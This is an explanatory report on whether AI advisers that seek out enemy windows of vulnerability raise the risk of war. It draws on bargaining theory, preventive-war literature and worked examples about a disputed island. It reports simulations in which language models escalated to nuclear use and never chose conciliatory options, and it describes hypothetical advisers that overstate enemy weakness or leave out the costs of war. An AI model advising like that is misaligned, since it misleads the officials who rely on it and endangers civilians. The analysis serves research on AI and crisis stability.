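# Do AI advisers that exploit enemy weakness make international crises more dangerous?

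## What is a window of vulnerability, and what makes an adviser opportunistic?

An international crisis is a dispute in which governments negotiate while keeping the option of using force. One long-studied danger is that a government will attack because it believes its rival is weak now but will be strong later. Armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence and draft options for commanders. A system that searches for moments of enemy weakness and recommends exploiting them could make that danger worse, or it could merely repeat what human staffs have always told their leaders.

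Suppose two states, A and B, both claim an island with a gas field beside it. In March, B withdraws its ageing air-defence missiles, and the replacements will not enter service until September. Only during those six months could A's aircraft reach B's ports and airfields with few losses. Meanwhile, the two governments are holding talks about the island.

Those talks are crisis bargaining, which is negotiation between states over a disputed good while either side can resort to force. The six months are a window of opportunity for A, a period in which a state can attack or coerce a rival on better terms than it expects to have later. They are a window of vulnerability for B, a period in which a state is open to attack or coercion. A can benefit from the gap without attacking, because its threat is stronger in May than in October and so it can demand more of the gas.

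A is the declining state in this story and B the rising state, even though A is stronger all summer, because the terms describe where each side's relative power is heading. A could be declining even while it buys aircraft. As the political scientist Jack Levy pointed out in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), a state whose forces are growing may still have a reason to act early if its adversary's forces are growing faster.

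Much of this vocabulary got its present form from another political scientist, Stephen Van Evera. His *Causes of War* (1999) defines a window as a period when a state's relative strength is declining or about to decline. In his usage, the declining state has a window of opportunity when its chance to attack is fading and a window of vulnerability when it is becoming less able to defend itself. One window can be both if the state expects to fall from dominance to helplessness. In the simpler usage, the would-be attacker has the opportunity and the exposed side has the vulnerability. That usage works better for discussing advice, because an adviser to A mostly looks at B.

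Windows also differ in length and origin. According to Van Evera, German leaders in 1914 saw two windows. They expected the longer one to last about three years, until Russia completed its military build-up in 1917. Within it was a window of a few weeks, because Germany could mobilise a month faster than Russia. Both came from changes within states. Other windows come from diplomacy, as when a state briefly has more allies than usual. The window created by B's missing missiles is short and internal in origin.

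In most disputes, both sides would prefer some settlements to war, and these settlements make up the bargaining range. A window of vulnerability can prevent a deal within that range by creating a commitment problem, because once B had rearmed, it would have reason to break any agreement it signed in May to divide the gas.

### Preventive war and preemptive attack

A preventive war is one that a state fights to forestall an unfavourable shift in power that it expects later. For example, A might bomb B's airfields in June because it will no longer be able to in October. Levy, in *Preventive War*, gives the logic as "better now than later". A preemptive attack is one that a state makes because it believes the enemy is about to strike, as when A's satellites show B's missile crews preparing to launch that night. A government that preempts would rather have no war but thinks it has no choice,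 while a government with a preventive motive wants the war soon, though it may try to make the other side start it. German leaders in 1914, for example, insisted on letting Russia mobilise first.

Levy classes Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as preventive and its 1967 strike on Egyptian airfields as preemptive. Van Evera also finds a preventive motive in the 1967 attack, because the Arab armies were still gathering and Israel's position worsened with each day of delay. The labels therefore fit motives better than wars, and Levy himself prefers to speak of a preventive motivation. He could think of no war that this motivation alone was sufficient to cause.

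The distinction matters because a remedy for one danger may not work for the other. Van Evera notes that better warning can reduce the risk of war where each side gains by moving first, but does nothing to prevent a war driven by a coming shift in power. Foreign observers at B's missile bases could assure A that B is not about to attack, but they would also confirm the week in which A's chance to attack ends.

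Van Evera holds that both adversaries have an incentive to preempt, since each gains by striking before the other, but that only the declining state has an incentive to wage preventive war. Levy disputes both claims. When both sides are considering a first strike, the stronger may do better to let the other go first, as Israel did in 1973. Two states can also each believe they are declining, as France and Prussia perhaps did before their war of 1870, either because one has misjudged the trend or because they measure power differently. That possibility deserves some attention when each government has its own AI adviser working from its own data.

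Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis has reason to strike first. B's gap in air defence lowers it by giving both sides such a reason. A has a preventive reason to attack, and B, expecting this, has a reason to hit A's bombers while they are still on the ground. If A then begins to fear that B might strike out of fear, the result is reciprocal fear, in which each side has a reason to strike because it fears the other will strike first. This is the best-known version of the problem, but Van Evera, in *Military Power and the Causes of War*, his lecture notes for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls it the least realistic and writes that it "almost never happens". He suggests that states seldom see themselves as threatening and so seldom expect others to fear them.

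The same notes list a simpler motive, which is gain. A might attack in June because the island is easy to take then, even if A has no fear of the future.

### Opportunistic, hawkish and accurate advisers

An opportunistic adviser, human or AI, recommends more aggressive action the weaker the enemy looks or the briefer the opportunity seems, and gives little weight to how the enemy might react. In 1904, for example, Japan's general staff urged war on Russia, warning that "if we let today's favorable opportunity slip by, it will never come again" (quoted in Van Evera).

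The definition concerns behaviour, so a tester doesn't need to know whether a model wants anything. The tester can give the model the same dispute several times, changing only the state of B's air defences and the date they will be restored, and see whether its advice changes. A merely hawkish adviser recommends force whatever the military balance, while an accurate adviser reports the weakness and recommends nothing. The opportunistic, hawkish and accurate advisers might respond to the island dispute as follows.

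| Adviser to A | B's defences work | B's defences are down for six months | B's defences are down for three more weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkish | Strike | Strike | Strike |
| Accurate | "The defences work" | "They are down until September" | "They return in three weeks" |
| Opportunistic | Keep talking | Threaten, and move bombers forward | Strike now |

A hawk may well do more harm than an opportunist over many crises, but a government can learn to discount a hawk's advice because it never varies. An opportunist recommends aggression only when the odds are good, which looks much like sound judgement.

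Up to a point this is sound judgement, since any competent staff considers the balance of forces and would notice that B has no missiles. The opportunist differs from the competent strategist in the last part of the definition, the neglect of B's reply. Levy sets out what bears on a decision to strike a rival before it crosses some threshold of military power: how likely and how costly its response would be, whether a limited strike would really degrade its forces, and how soon it could rebuild them. An adviser is opportunistic if it tells A's leaders how few aircraft they would lose in June but leaves out B's submarines, B's allies and the air force B would build afterwards.

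The accurate adviser can also do harm. A's leaders can read a correct report about the missiles and reach the aggressive conclusion on their own. A system told to look only for enemy weaknesses could describe each one truthfully and still give its readers a lopsided picture. The danger therefore depends a good deal on the advisory objective, the goal that an adviser's makers or users set for it, such as winning, avoiding war or finding a settlement.

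### Language models in military staffs

The AI advisers discussed here are mostly large language models, which are programs that developers train on enormous amounts of text until they can continue almost any passage plausibly, one fragment at a time. Further training, on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers, makes them follow instructions, summarise documents and work through problems in writing. Engineers call a model an agent when they connect it to databases and other software and let it take many steps without human intervention.

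Official American documents describe uses of AI close to those this report examines. In a strategy memorandum issued in January, the US Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, ordered work on AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it. The department wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. It also told its staff to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment is the degree to which a system does what its users intend. The memorandum also includes Project Grant, which aims to turn deterrence from "static postures" into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The department did not explain there what that would involve, but an opportunistic adviser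 would recommend when to put pressure on a rival.

The decision-support project is now called Agent Network. According to the Department of War's press release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds, while commanders still make every decision. Such software could find windows of vulnerability very quickly. But the department presents it as a tool for targeting and battle management, and choosing among targets is very different from deciding, as a president does, whether to go to war.

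Everyday use is broader and more routine. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a website for its staff, with a version of Google's Gemini, and it added versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez) lists planning, policy, logistics and administration among the unclassified work that the military ChatGPT supports. Fortune (2026) reported that the department counted 1.7 million users in a workforce of about three million. Commercial models also run on classified systems, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). One such system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes as the Pentagon's flagship AI platform for command and control and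 for combining intelligence. In November the Pentagon would not confirm to Vincent who directs the Maven programme. Outsiders are unlikely to learn soon what objectives such systems are given, and those objectives may determine whether the systems behave opportunistically.

### The three links in the claim of amplification

For AI advice to make crises more dangerous, three things have to happen:

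1. The adviser finds windows, or overstates them, and recommends using them.
2. Leaders act on the advice in some cases where they would otherwise have waited.
3. The rival reacts to the prospect of such advice in a way that adds to the danger.

Experiments on the models are the best evidence of how an AI adviser behaves. In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. According to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the 21 games, and no model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. These totals are alarming, but by themselves they would fit a hawk as well as an opportunist. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to vary the enemy's weakness or the time remaining while keeping the rest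 of the crisis the same.

Van Evera calls windows "common in perception, rare in reality", and in *Causes of War* he argues that a false window has the same effects as a real one, since governments respond to what they believe. A model that overstated B's weakness could therefore do damage even if no window existed. But the historical standard of comparison is human staffs, who have made this mistake for centuries, and an accurate estimate from a model might lead a government to decide against war.

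The useful evidence on whether leaders act on AI advice comes from experiments in which officials or officers receive such advice, and from records of real decisions. User counts show how many people use AI but are weak evidence of its influence. The advice may also reach leaders indirectly. One US official told Vincent that, under a new rule, nobody on the official's team may bring in work that has not gone through AI at least once. A leader in such an office could mistake a model's suggestion for a trusted colleague's judgement. Payne told Axios that models are already "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists". However, governments have often declined to exploit a window of vulnerability that they could clearly see. Levy observes that the United States did not attack to stop the Soviet Union or China from acquiring nuclear weapons.

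The rival's reaction is the hardest part to observe. It depends on what B believes about A's advisers and leaders, and B can be wrong. B might strike A's airfields in May because it fears an AI adviser that A's generals routinely ignore. Or it might offer concessions, hurry its new missiles into service or borrow some from an ally, since a rising state has good reason to put off a war until it is stronger. Bargaining theory can show when each response would make sense, and simulations with a model on each side can show what the models do. There is less historical evidence. Levy complains that most case studies of preventive war concentrate on the attacker and neglect how the rising state saw its position, including whether it feared an attack or considered striking first. Russia in 1914 is one of the better-documented exceptions. Van Evera argues that its leaders mobilised early partly because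 they knew Germany was considering a preventive war against them.

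## Why would rivals fight over a shift in power when both would gain from a deal?

Governments that go to war lose lives and money that they could have kept by agreeing beforehand to the terms that ended the war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon treated this waste as the central puzzle about war. Showing that a government expected to gain from attacking does not solve the puzzle. An explanation must also show what kept the two sides from a settlement that both would have preferred.

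### The bargaining range

Fearon imagines two people dividing $100. They keep whatever split they agree on, but either can instead start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the full $100. An even chance of $100 is worth $50 on average, so after the $20 cost, a fight is worth $30 to each. Both therefore do better than fighting under any split that gives each of them at least $31.

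The same reasoning applies to the island and its gas field. Let the whole prize be worth 1, p be A's chance of winning a war, and cA and cB be each side's cost of fighting. War is then worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. If a settlement gives A a share x and B the rest, A prefers it to war when x is above p − cA, and B prefers it when x is below p + cB. The bargaining range lies between those two points, so its width is cA + cB, the combined cost of fighting, whatever the value of p.

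A lasting weakness therefore changes the terms of a settlement without by itself causing war. Suppose B's air defences fail for good, so that A's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and war costs each side 0.1. The range of shares for A that both sides prefer to war moves from 0.3–0.5 to 0.7–0.9 but stays 0.2 wide. A will demand more of the gas, perhaps with threats, and B will give way because it would lose more by fighting. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that in a simple model where both sides know all the facts, a state would always rather buy off its rival than fight, however much it has to concede. Powell thought this a strange way to read 1939, because Britain fought after coming to understand what Hitler wanted, and for that reason. He looked for causes of war that do not depend on ignorance.

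One such cause does not require a shift in power. Powell finds that if two states must arm heavily year after year to deter each other, and this burden is greater than what a war would destroy, at least one of them may prefer to fight to end the burden.

The bargaining range also exists only if leaders are not drawn to risk and there is some way to share the prize. Sharing is easier than it looks, since states can pay each other, link one dispute to another or even draw lots. Fearon notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell adds that both sides would do better with a lottery than a war with the same odds, even over an island that nobody could divide, though it is hard to make the loser accept the result.

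Finally, the two sides must roughly agree about the odds. If each of the two people dividing $100 felt sure of winning, each would value the fight at $80, and no split could satisfy both. A bad adviser could create this false confidence, but war can also break out when both sides judge the odds correctly.

### A promise that the rising state would break

Suppose B's new missiles will arrive in September, and the coming year has two periods, the six months before they arrive and the six months after. The gas is worth 1 in each period. A wins a war with probability p1 if it fights now and with a lower probability, p2, if it fights later. The winner holds the island for every remaining period, and the war costs each side k for each of those periods. B makes the offers, so A can only accept or fight. Both governments know all of this.

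A's leaders have to begin with the later period. A war then would be worth p2 − k to them, so B will offer exactly that much and A will accept it. In the first period, an immediate war is worth 2p1 − 2k to A. To prevent it, B can offer at most all of the gas for six months, worth 1, and A knows that only p2 − k will follow. A therefore attacks if

2p1 − 2k > 1 + p2 − k, which simplifies to 2p1 − p2 > 1 + k.

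With p1 = 0.8, p2 = 0.4 and k = 0.1, war gives A 1.4. The best credible peace deal gives A 1 now and 0.3 later, for a total of 1.3. So A fights, and B gets 0.2.

Both states could do better than war. If A received all the gas now and 0.45 of it later, A would have 1.45 instead of 1.4 and B would have 0.55 instead of 0.2. Any later share for A between 0.4 and 0.8 would leave both better off than war. But once the missiles arrive, B can either keep its word and hold 0.55 of the gas or offer A 0.3 and hold 0.7. A will take the 0.3, because by then a war is worth no more than that. A's leaders can work this out in March. They need a later share of more than 0.4 to prefer a deal but can count on only 0.3, so the two states fight a war that leaves them with 0.4 less in total than a deal would.

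This is the commitment problem. Fearon derived it in a model with infinitely many periods, where the rising state makes the demands, as B does here. In his account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it fears a later invasion. The problem can arise even if B is neither greedy nor deceitful, since a friendly government in B would still have a stronger bargaining position in September and a reason to use it. Fearon writes that a Russian promise in 1914 to stay out of the Balkans would have been "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing".

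A also has a commitment problem. If it could commit in March to fighting in September unless it received at least 0.45, B would keep the bargain, because war at that point would leave B with only 0.5. But A's threat, like B's promise, isn't credible, because A would gain nothing by carrying it out in September.

Because nobody in the example makes a mistake, more accurate advice would not prevent this war.

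### What would restore the peace

Small changes to the example are enough to produce a deal.

| Situation | War now, for A | Best believable peace, for A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B recovers in September (p1 = 0.8, p2 = 0.4, k = 0.1) | 1.4 | 1.3 | War |
| B never recovers (p2 = 0.8) | 1.4 | 1.7 | Deal |
| B recovers only halfway (p2 = 0.6) | 1.4 | 1.5 | Deal |
| War is more costly (k = 0.25) | 1.1 | 1.15 | Deal |
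| A makes the offers in September | 1.4 | 1.5 | Deal |

B's weakness is dangerous here because it is temporary. If B never recovered, A would be just as strong in March, but the two would reach a deal. The cost of war, k, also matters, and in this example any value above 0.2 keeps the peace. Anything that makes war seem less costly, whether a new weapon or a staff estimate that leaves out B's submarines, makes war more likely.

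The result also depends on how much A's leaders care about the future. A government that thought only about the next six months would value war at 0.7 and accept 0.7 of the gas. B would gladly give up that share, since it could expect 0.7 for itself after September. A attacks only if it gives the later period more than three-quarters of the weight it gives the present one. Preventive war comes from looking ahead, which is usually a virtue in a government and which planners and advisers are meant to encourage.

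B's problem is partly a shortage of cash. Powell points out in a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, that the weak side can offer at most all of today's prize plus whatever it can credibly concede later. Loans or foreign aid would raise that limit. If B borrowed slightly more than 0.1 abroad and gave it to A in March, A would have no reason to attack, and B could repay the loan out of the 0.7 it will hold later.

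An outside guarantor could also help by penalizing B for breaking its promise of 0.45. B gains 0.15 by breaking it, so any penalty above 0.15 would make the promise believable. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a much larger shift, in which other governments fear that advanced AI will give the United States the power to threaten their survival. They doubt that damage to America's reputation could outweigh the gains from using such power, and they note that the people in office, and their aims, may change before anyone can test the promise. So they also consider "foreclosure guarantees", measures that would make the threatening act very difficult or impossible. But they think weaker reassurance might be enough if rivals are unsure that the United States will ever gain such an advantage.

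### How large the shift has to be

Powell's general test measures a state's power by what it could secure through war. The bargaining surplus is what remains of the total prize after subtracting both states' power. If the rising state's power grows by more than this surplus from one period to the next, the states will fight, whichever side makes the offers.

The island dispute does not meet that test. B could secure 0.2 by fighting in March and 0.5 by fighting in September, and this rise of 0.3 is smaller than the surplus of 0.4. A attacks only because B will set the terms in September. If A could set them, it would demand 0.5 of the gas, and peace would be worth 1.5 to A, more than war. But if the new missiles cut A's later chance of winning to 0.2, B's power would rise by 0.5, which is more than the surplus, and A would attack even if it expected to set the terms.

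Over a longer future, a smaller shift in power can be enough to cause war, because a single period of generous concessions is worth less relative to the whole. In Powell's endless version, the declining state makes the offers and war destroys a fixed fraction of everything the states are fighting over. If that fraction is a fifth and both sides are very patient, a lasting shift of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of victory leads to war.

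The test also covers preemptive attacks. A state that negotiates instead of striking first gives its rival the chance to strike first, and Powell treats this as a shift in power like any other. In Fearon's version, no settlement can hold if striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. With costs of 0.1 each, an increase of more than 0.2 would rule out a settlement. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often been that large. He suggests that it more often narrows the range of workable settlements and makes other causes of war harder to overcome.

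### Trading away future power

The most serious objection to this account is that states can bargain over power itself. If A fears B's future strength, B can give some of it up. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) presents a two-period model in which each offer divides both the territory and the military resources that set each side's odds of winning a war in the next period. In this model, war never occurs, however large or rapid the coming shift would have been.

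In the island dispute, B could cancel part of its missile order so that A's chance of winning in September is 0.5 instead of 0.4. A could then count on 0.4 of the gas later. If A also got all of the gas now, its total would be 1.4, as much as it would get from war. B would have 0.6, three times what war would leave it. This deal works where the promise failed because B gives up the missiles while A can still attack, so B has no promise left to break later.

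Chadefaux points to real bargains of this kind. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States scrapped warships that would have given it the world's strongest fleet, and in 1951 France and West Germany placed their coal and steel industries under a joint authority. He suspects that such restraint is more common than it looks, because a state that expects an arms programme to provoke a war may never start it.

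In 1995, Fearon wrote that a rising state might have good reason to limit its own strength, and that this could solve the commitment problem if states can reliably transfer the sources of power. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) examines when such transfers keep the peace. In its model, two states bargain over territory that also makes its owner stronger. They never fight as long as a small transfer changes the odds of victory only slightly. One state may lose its land piece by piece, but no single piece is worth a war. War becomes possible if the odds jump when a state gains a particular river or mountain pass.

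Powell then showed that how big the jump in power must be to cause war depends on which state makes the offers. If the state gaining power makes them, any jump can lead to war if the states are patient enough. If the state losing power makes them, it keeps what war would have destroyed, so it can accept a bigger loss of power without fighting. When war would destroy a fifth of the value at stake, the jump must then be at least 25 percentage points to cause war.

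Chadefaux also gives several reasons why a trade might fail. A state cannot hand over its soldiers' experience or morale, or give up half of its first nuclear weapon. If its strength comes from economic growth, limiting its power means making itself poorer, and he doubts that China would do that merely to reassure its neighbours. A rising state that cares less about the future than its rival does may also refuse to concede enough today. And a strong state that uses pressure to hold its rival back may bring on the war it fears. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, show that a weaker state may choose to fight if a stronger one severely restricts its growth.

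The objection therefore shows that a coming shift in power is not enough by itself to cause war. The two sides must also be unable or unwilling to limit the shift. Missiles are easier to count and cancel than economic growth, so B has a better chance than most rising states of avoiding war by agreeing to a limit. Even so, B may want the missiles for protection against another neighbour, and a crisis lasting a few weeks leaves little time to negotiate and verify a limit.

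### Doubts about the model

In his handbook chapter, Powell raises a doubt about his own theory. A shift larger than the whole bargaining surplus seems very large, and a state that sees one coming can usually offset part of it by spending more on arms. The best statistical support he could cite came from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power make their policies harder to undo. A few seats can change control of a legislature, but it is much less clear what would shift the balance between countries so abruptly, though a change of alliances might. He concluded that it was still an open question how important shifting power is as a cause of conflict.

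A sudden gap in air defences is the kind of abrupt change the theory requires. But the fall from 0.8 to 0.4 in the island dispute is an assumption, and real staffs have no reliable way to measure such numbers. *War Is in the Error Term* goes further, arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If that is right, the model can show which changes make war more likely but cannot predict whether a given crisis will end in war.

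The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker. Powell relaxes this assumption by letting a ruling faction choose between war and a settlement. If winning a war would sufficiently improve its chances of staying in office, the faction may reject terms that would leave the country as a whole better off. A's leaders might then attack in June even though a deal would be better for their country.

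## How could an adviser that looks for weakness raise the risk of war?

The analysis so far assumes that A's leaders know their chances of winning and what they would lose by fighting. Real leaders get these estimates from their staffs, and now sometimes from software, so advice can lead to war in a dispute that would otherwise have ended in a deal. In the island dispute, A attacks in March if 2p1 − p2 > 1 + k, where p1 and p2 are its chances of winning before and after B rearms and k is each side's loss per period from war. An adviser can persuade A that this condition holds by getting one of these numbers wrong or by getting them all right. It can also cause a war that A never meant to fight by misjudging how much B will concede.

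### Overstating the present advantage

Suppose A's true chance of winning is 0.7 now and 0.4 later, and k is 0.1. War is then worth 1.2 to A, while B can credibly offer up to 1.3, so the two reach a deal. If an adviser instead reports A's present chance as 0.8, A's leaders believe that war is worth 1.4, which is more than B can credibly offer. They reject a deal worth up to 1.3 and fight a war that is actually worth 1.2. B gets 0.4 from the war, when it would have kept at least 0.7 under a deal.

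An error in p1 counts twice as much as an error in p2, because whoever wins now holds the island for both periods, while whoever wins in September holds it for only one. With ten periods, the ratio would be ten to nine. So the size of error that turns this deal into a war depends on what the adviser gets wrong.

| Error in the advice | Any error larger than this causes war |
|---|---|
| Chance of winning now too high | 0.05 |
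| Chance of winning later too low | 0.10 |
| Both chances too high by the same amount | 0.10 |
| Chance now too high and chance later too low by the same amount | 0.033 each |

A military staff that always overrates its own forces exaggerates the chances of winning both now and later, so its errors partly cancel when the two are compared. An adviser that looks for windows of enemy weakness is more likely to exaggerate the difference between the two chances, and those errors add up. It can cause a war by misjudging each chance by less than four percentage points, and no one can measure the chances nearly that precisely.

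Language models make large errors when intelligence is poor. The benchmark *WARBENCH* (2026) put models through 136 military scenarios and scored their decisions from 0 to 1. When contradictory reports made up 40% of the intelligence, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 0.84 to 0.48. Newer models have replaced it, and the scores don't show whether a model saw too much weakness or too little. But the benchmark also found that models short of information fixated on the most basic figures they had. An adviser might therefore focus on a count of missing missile batteries and neglect how B's allies are likely to act. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that miscalculation could be a particular danger when policymakers face a flood of AI-generated data and have little time to decide.

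### Undercounting the costs

With chances of 0.8 and 0.4, a war cost of 0.25 per period was enough to keep the peace. If an adviser leaves out B's submarines and estimates the cost at 0.1 per period, A's leaders expect 1.4 from a war and attack. They get 1.1, slightly less than the 1.15 that B could have offered.

An adviser that underestimates the cost of war in general causes this war only if it puts k below 0.2, because a lower cost also strengthens A's threats in September, which makes peace look better too. If the adviser underestimates only the cost of fighting this summer, any figure below 0.225 is enough to cause the war. The second mistake is therefore more dangerous, since a smaller error leads to war.

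A leader whose adviser undercounts the costs of war decides much like a leader who does not have to bear them. In *Political Bias and War* (2007), the economists Jackson and Morelli define a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country stands to lose. A leader with a bias of 1 is unbiased and weighs war as the whole country would. A general who would gain power from a victory has a bias above 1, and a politician who would lose office after a defeat may have one below 1. If an adviser reports a cost of 0.1 instead of 0.25, an unbiased leader decides as if three-fifths of the cost would fall on someone else. Elections and parliaments can make leaders answer for the costs of a war, but they give less protection if leaders don't know those costs beforehand.

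Jackson and Morelli also show why a government might want some bias. In their example, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. A war destroys a tenth of each country's wealth, and the winner takes 40% of the loser's. A leader with a bias above 1.5 wants to attack. Two unbiased leaders who can sign binding treaties never fight. If one leader has a bias of 3 and the other is unbiased, the unbiased side pays 10 to keep the peace, which is what a war would cost it on average. If both have a bias of 3, no payment can prevent the war.

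A country can therefore benefit from a leader who is biased towards war, as long as the other side's leader is not. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, which extends the model to long-serving leaders, finds that a country able to choose its leader will always choose one with this bias. By the same reasoning, a government might knowingly buy an adviser that understates the losses a war would bring, to extract concessions.

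The profitable amount of bias depends on the dispute. If the winner takes 60% of the loser's wealth instead of 40%, the highest bias that still brings in a payment falls from 3 to 2, and a leader with a bias of 3 ends up at war. A government that chooses its adviser in peacetime cannot know which crisis it will face.

### Finding real windows

An adviser can also raise the risk of war without making any mistake. Suppose B has secretly withdrawn its missiles, and A's staff believes that A's chance of winning is 0.4 all year. B can then avoid war by offering A only 0.3 of the gas in each period, so A gets 0.6 in total and B gets 1.4. An AI system then finds from satellite images and shipping records that the missiles are gone, and correctly reports a chance of 0.8. A now expects war to yield 1.4, which is more than B can credibly offer, so A attacks. Compared with the peaceful division, A is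 0.8 better off, while B is 1.2 worse off. The war destroys the remaining 0.4.

A's government would want this adviser, and given its own interests it would be right to. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a small game with a similar structure. Two players each choose one of two places to search for a treasure, and they split it if they choose the same place. Without information, each gets half of it on average. If an AI privately tells one player the location, that player gets three-quarters on average. If the AI tells both, each is back to half. In that game, one player's gain equals the other's loss. In the crisis, however, B loses more than A gains, because A can use what it has learned only by fighting.

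Che and Kartik (2007), in *Opinions as Incentives*, model a decision-maker who chooses among advisers with the same goals but different beliefs. In their model, an adviser who disagrees more with the decision-maker works harder to gather evidence but discloses less of what it finds. If this carries over to software, a system built on the assumption that enemies have hidden weaknesses would find more real opportunities to exploit them than a neutral staff would, but its users would hear less of the evidence against those weaknesses.

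In the model in *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026), the danger of war does not grow steadily as military information gets cheaper. One state makes a final offer, and its rival can first pay to learn its own strength in secret. This knowledge is most likely to change the rival's decision when the offer is one it would only just accept without it. Hard bargaining therefore encourages the rival to investigate.

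Suppose war could be worth anything from 0.3 to 0.5 to the receiving state, depending on costs it does not yet know, and the two sides' war costs add up to 0.2 on average. If investigating costs less than about 0.006, the receiver always does it, and war follows in a quarter of cases. As the cost rises towards 0.025, the receiver investigates less often. The other side then meets an informed rival less often, so it offers less, and the risk of war climbs to a third. Above 0.025, nobody investigates and there is no war. AI that brought the cost just below 0.025 would therefore make war more likely, and AI that then brought it below 0.006 would lower the risk again, but only to a quarter. The model leaves out any coming shift in power and concerns a state's knowledge of itself, so it has little direct bearing on spying on B. But it is a reason not to assume that every improvement in military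 analysis moves the risk in the same direction.

### Demanding too much

A's leaders may also end up in a war they didn't intend while trying to get a better deal. Fearon's other main explanation for war, besides the commitment problem, is that each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that its rival does not, and has reasons to misrepresent them.

Leave aside any future shift in power. Let A have a 0.6 chance of winning and a war cost of 0.1, so that war is worth 0.5 to A. B may be weak, in which case it would give up as much as 0.9 of the gas to avoid fighting, or tough, in which case it would give up at most 0.7. A can demand 0.7 and be sure of getting it. If A demands 0.9, a weak B gives in and a tough B fights. With q as the chance that B is weak, the high demand is worth

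0.9q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.4q,

which is more than 0.7 only if q is above 0.5.

Suppose q is really 0.4. If A's leaders know this, they demand 0.7, and there is no risk of war. But if the adviser puts q at 0.6, the high demand appears to be worth 0.74, so they make it. B is actually tough 60% of the time, so the risk of war rises from zero to 60%.

The error lowers A's expected payoff only slightly, from 0.7 to 0.66. It is also hard to notice, because in four crises out of ten B backs down, A gets 0.9 and the advice looks good. Even an accurate estimate would not make the high demand safe. If q really were 0.6, A would be right to demand 0.9, and the two would still go to war 40% of the time. Human leaders have long underrated their opponents' resolve, and Payne, in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), likens the misjudgements in his simulated crises to those made before the First World War.

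This can happen even if the leader isn't gullible. *War as an Internal Information Problem*, a draft paper by Davis (2021), models a state whose intelligence agency favours war and knows whether the state is strong, middling or hopelessly weak. The agency doesn't want to lose a war, so it admits hopeless weakness but otherwise reports strength. The leader knows this, so a report of strength is still worth acting on because it rules out hopeless weakness. But the leader can't tell whether the state is strong or middling, and if strength is likely enough, demands what a strong state could get. If the state is actually middling, that demand leads to war.

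These examples allow only one demand, which B must accept or reject, but real negotiators can make further offers. *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?* finds that states can reach a peaceful agreement through offers and counter-offers, despite what they hide from each other, as long as the dissatisfied state is not too impatient. An adviser that keeps telling A's leaders that their chance ends in three weeks makes them impatient, and so makes a peaceful agreement less likely.

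### Better estimates and deterrence

By the same arithmetic, an accurate adviser can also lower the risk of war. If A's leaders believe their chance of winning is 0.8 when it is 0.7, an accurate adviser prevents a war. If they put q at 0.6 and the adviser corrects it to 0.4, the risk falls from 60 per cent to zero. Van Evera's claim that most windows are illusions strengthens the case for accurate advisers, because they would have more false windows to dismiss than real ones to discover. Some historical evidence also supports the idea. Gibilisco and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tchaouchev of fifteenth-century gunpowder artillery, which found that early uncertainty about cannons fuelled conflict and that later battlefield demonstrations reduced it by bringing states' beliefs into line.

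However, everyone could see what cannons did to a wall, while an adviser reports privately to one government. The confidence also has to be justified. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that certainty about an opponent's forces promotes peace when the evidence warrants it, but can make war more likely when leaders and advisers overstate how precise their information is. He finds this error most common when leaders have no combat experience or when the officials in charge of diplomacy take no part in the estimates. A defence ministry that ran its own AI adviser without consulting those officials would risk the same error.

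States also try to keep rivals guessing. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* shows that they have reason to leave rivals uncertain about their armaments even though this creates a risk of war. A LessWrong forum post, *AI prediction services and risks of war*, therefore predicts that new kinds of secrecy will replace those that AI defeats. It tentatively suggests that better prediction would make war less likely between a great power and a small one but would change little between two great powers.

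The other argument in favour of such advisers is deterrence. Suppose B's missiles are not already on order, as they were in the original story, and B decides in March whether to order them, with A able to see the decision. If B orders, A attacks and B gets 0.2. If B stays weak, the two reach a deal and B gets 0.6. So B does not order, and there is no war. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, reach this result for military investment in general, which they hold causes most large and rapid shifts in power. They find that when a rival can see the decision to invest perfectly, its threat of preventive war deters the shift and keeps the peace.

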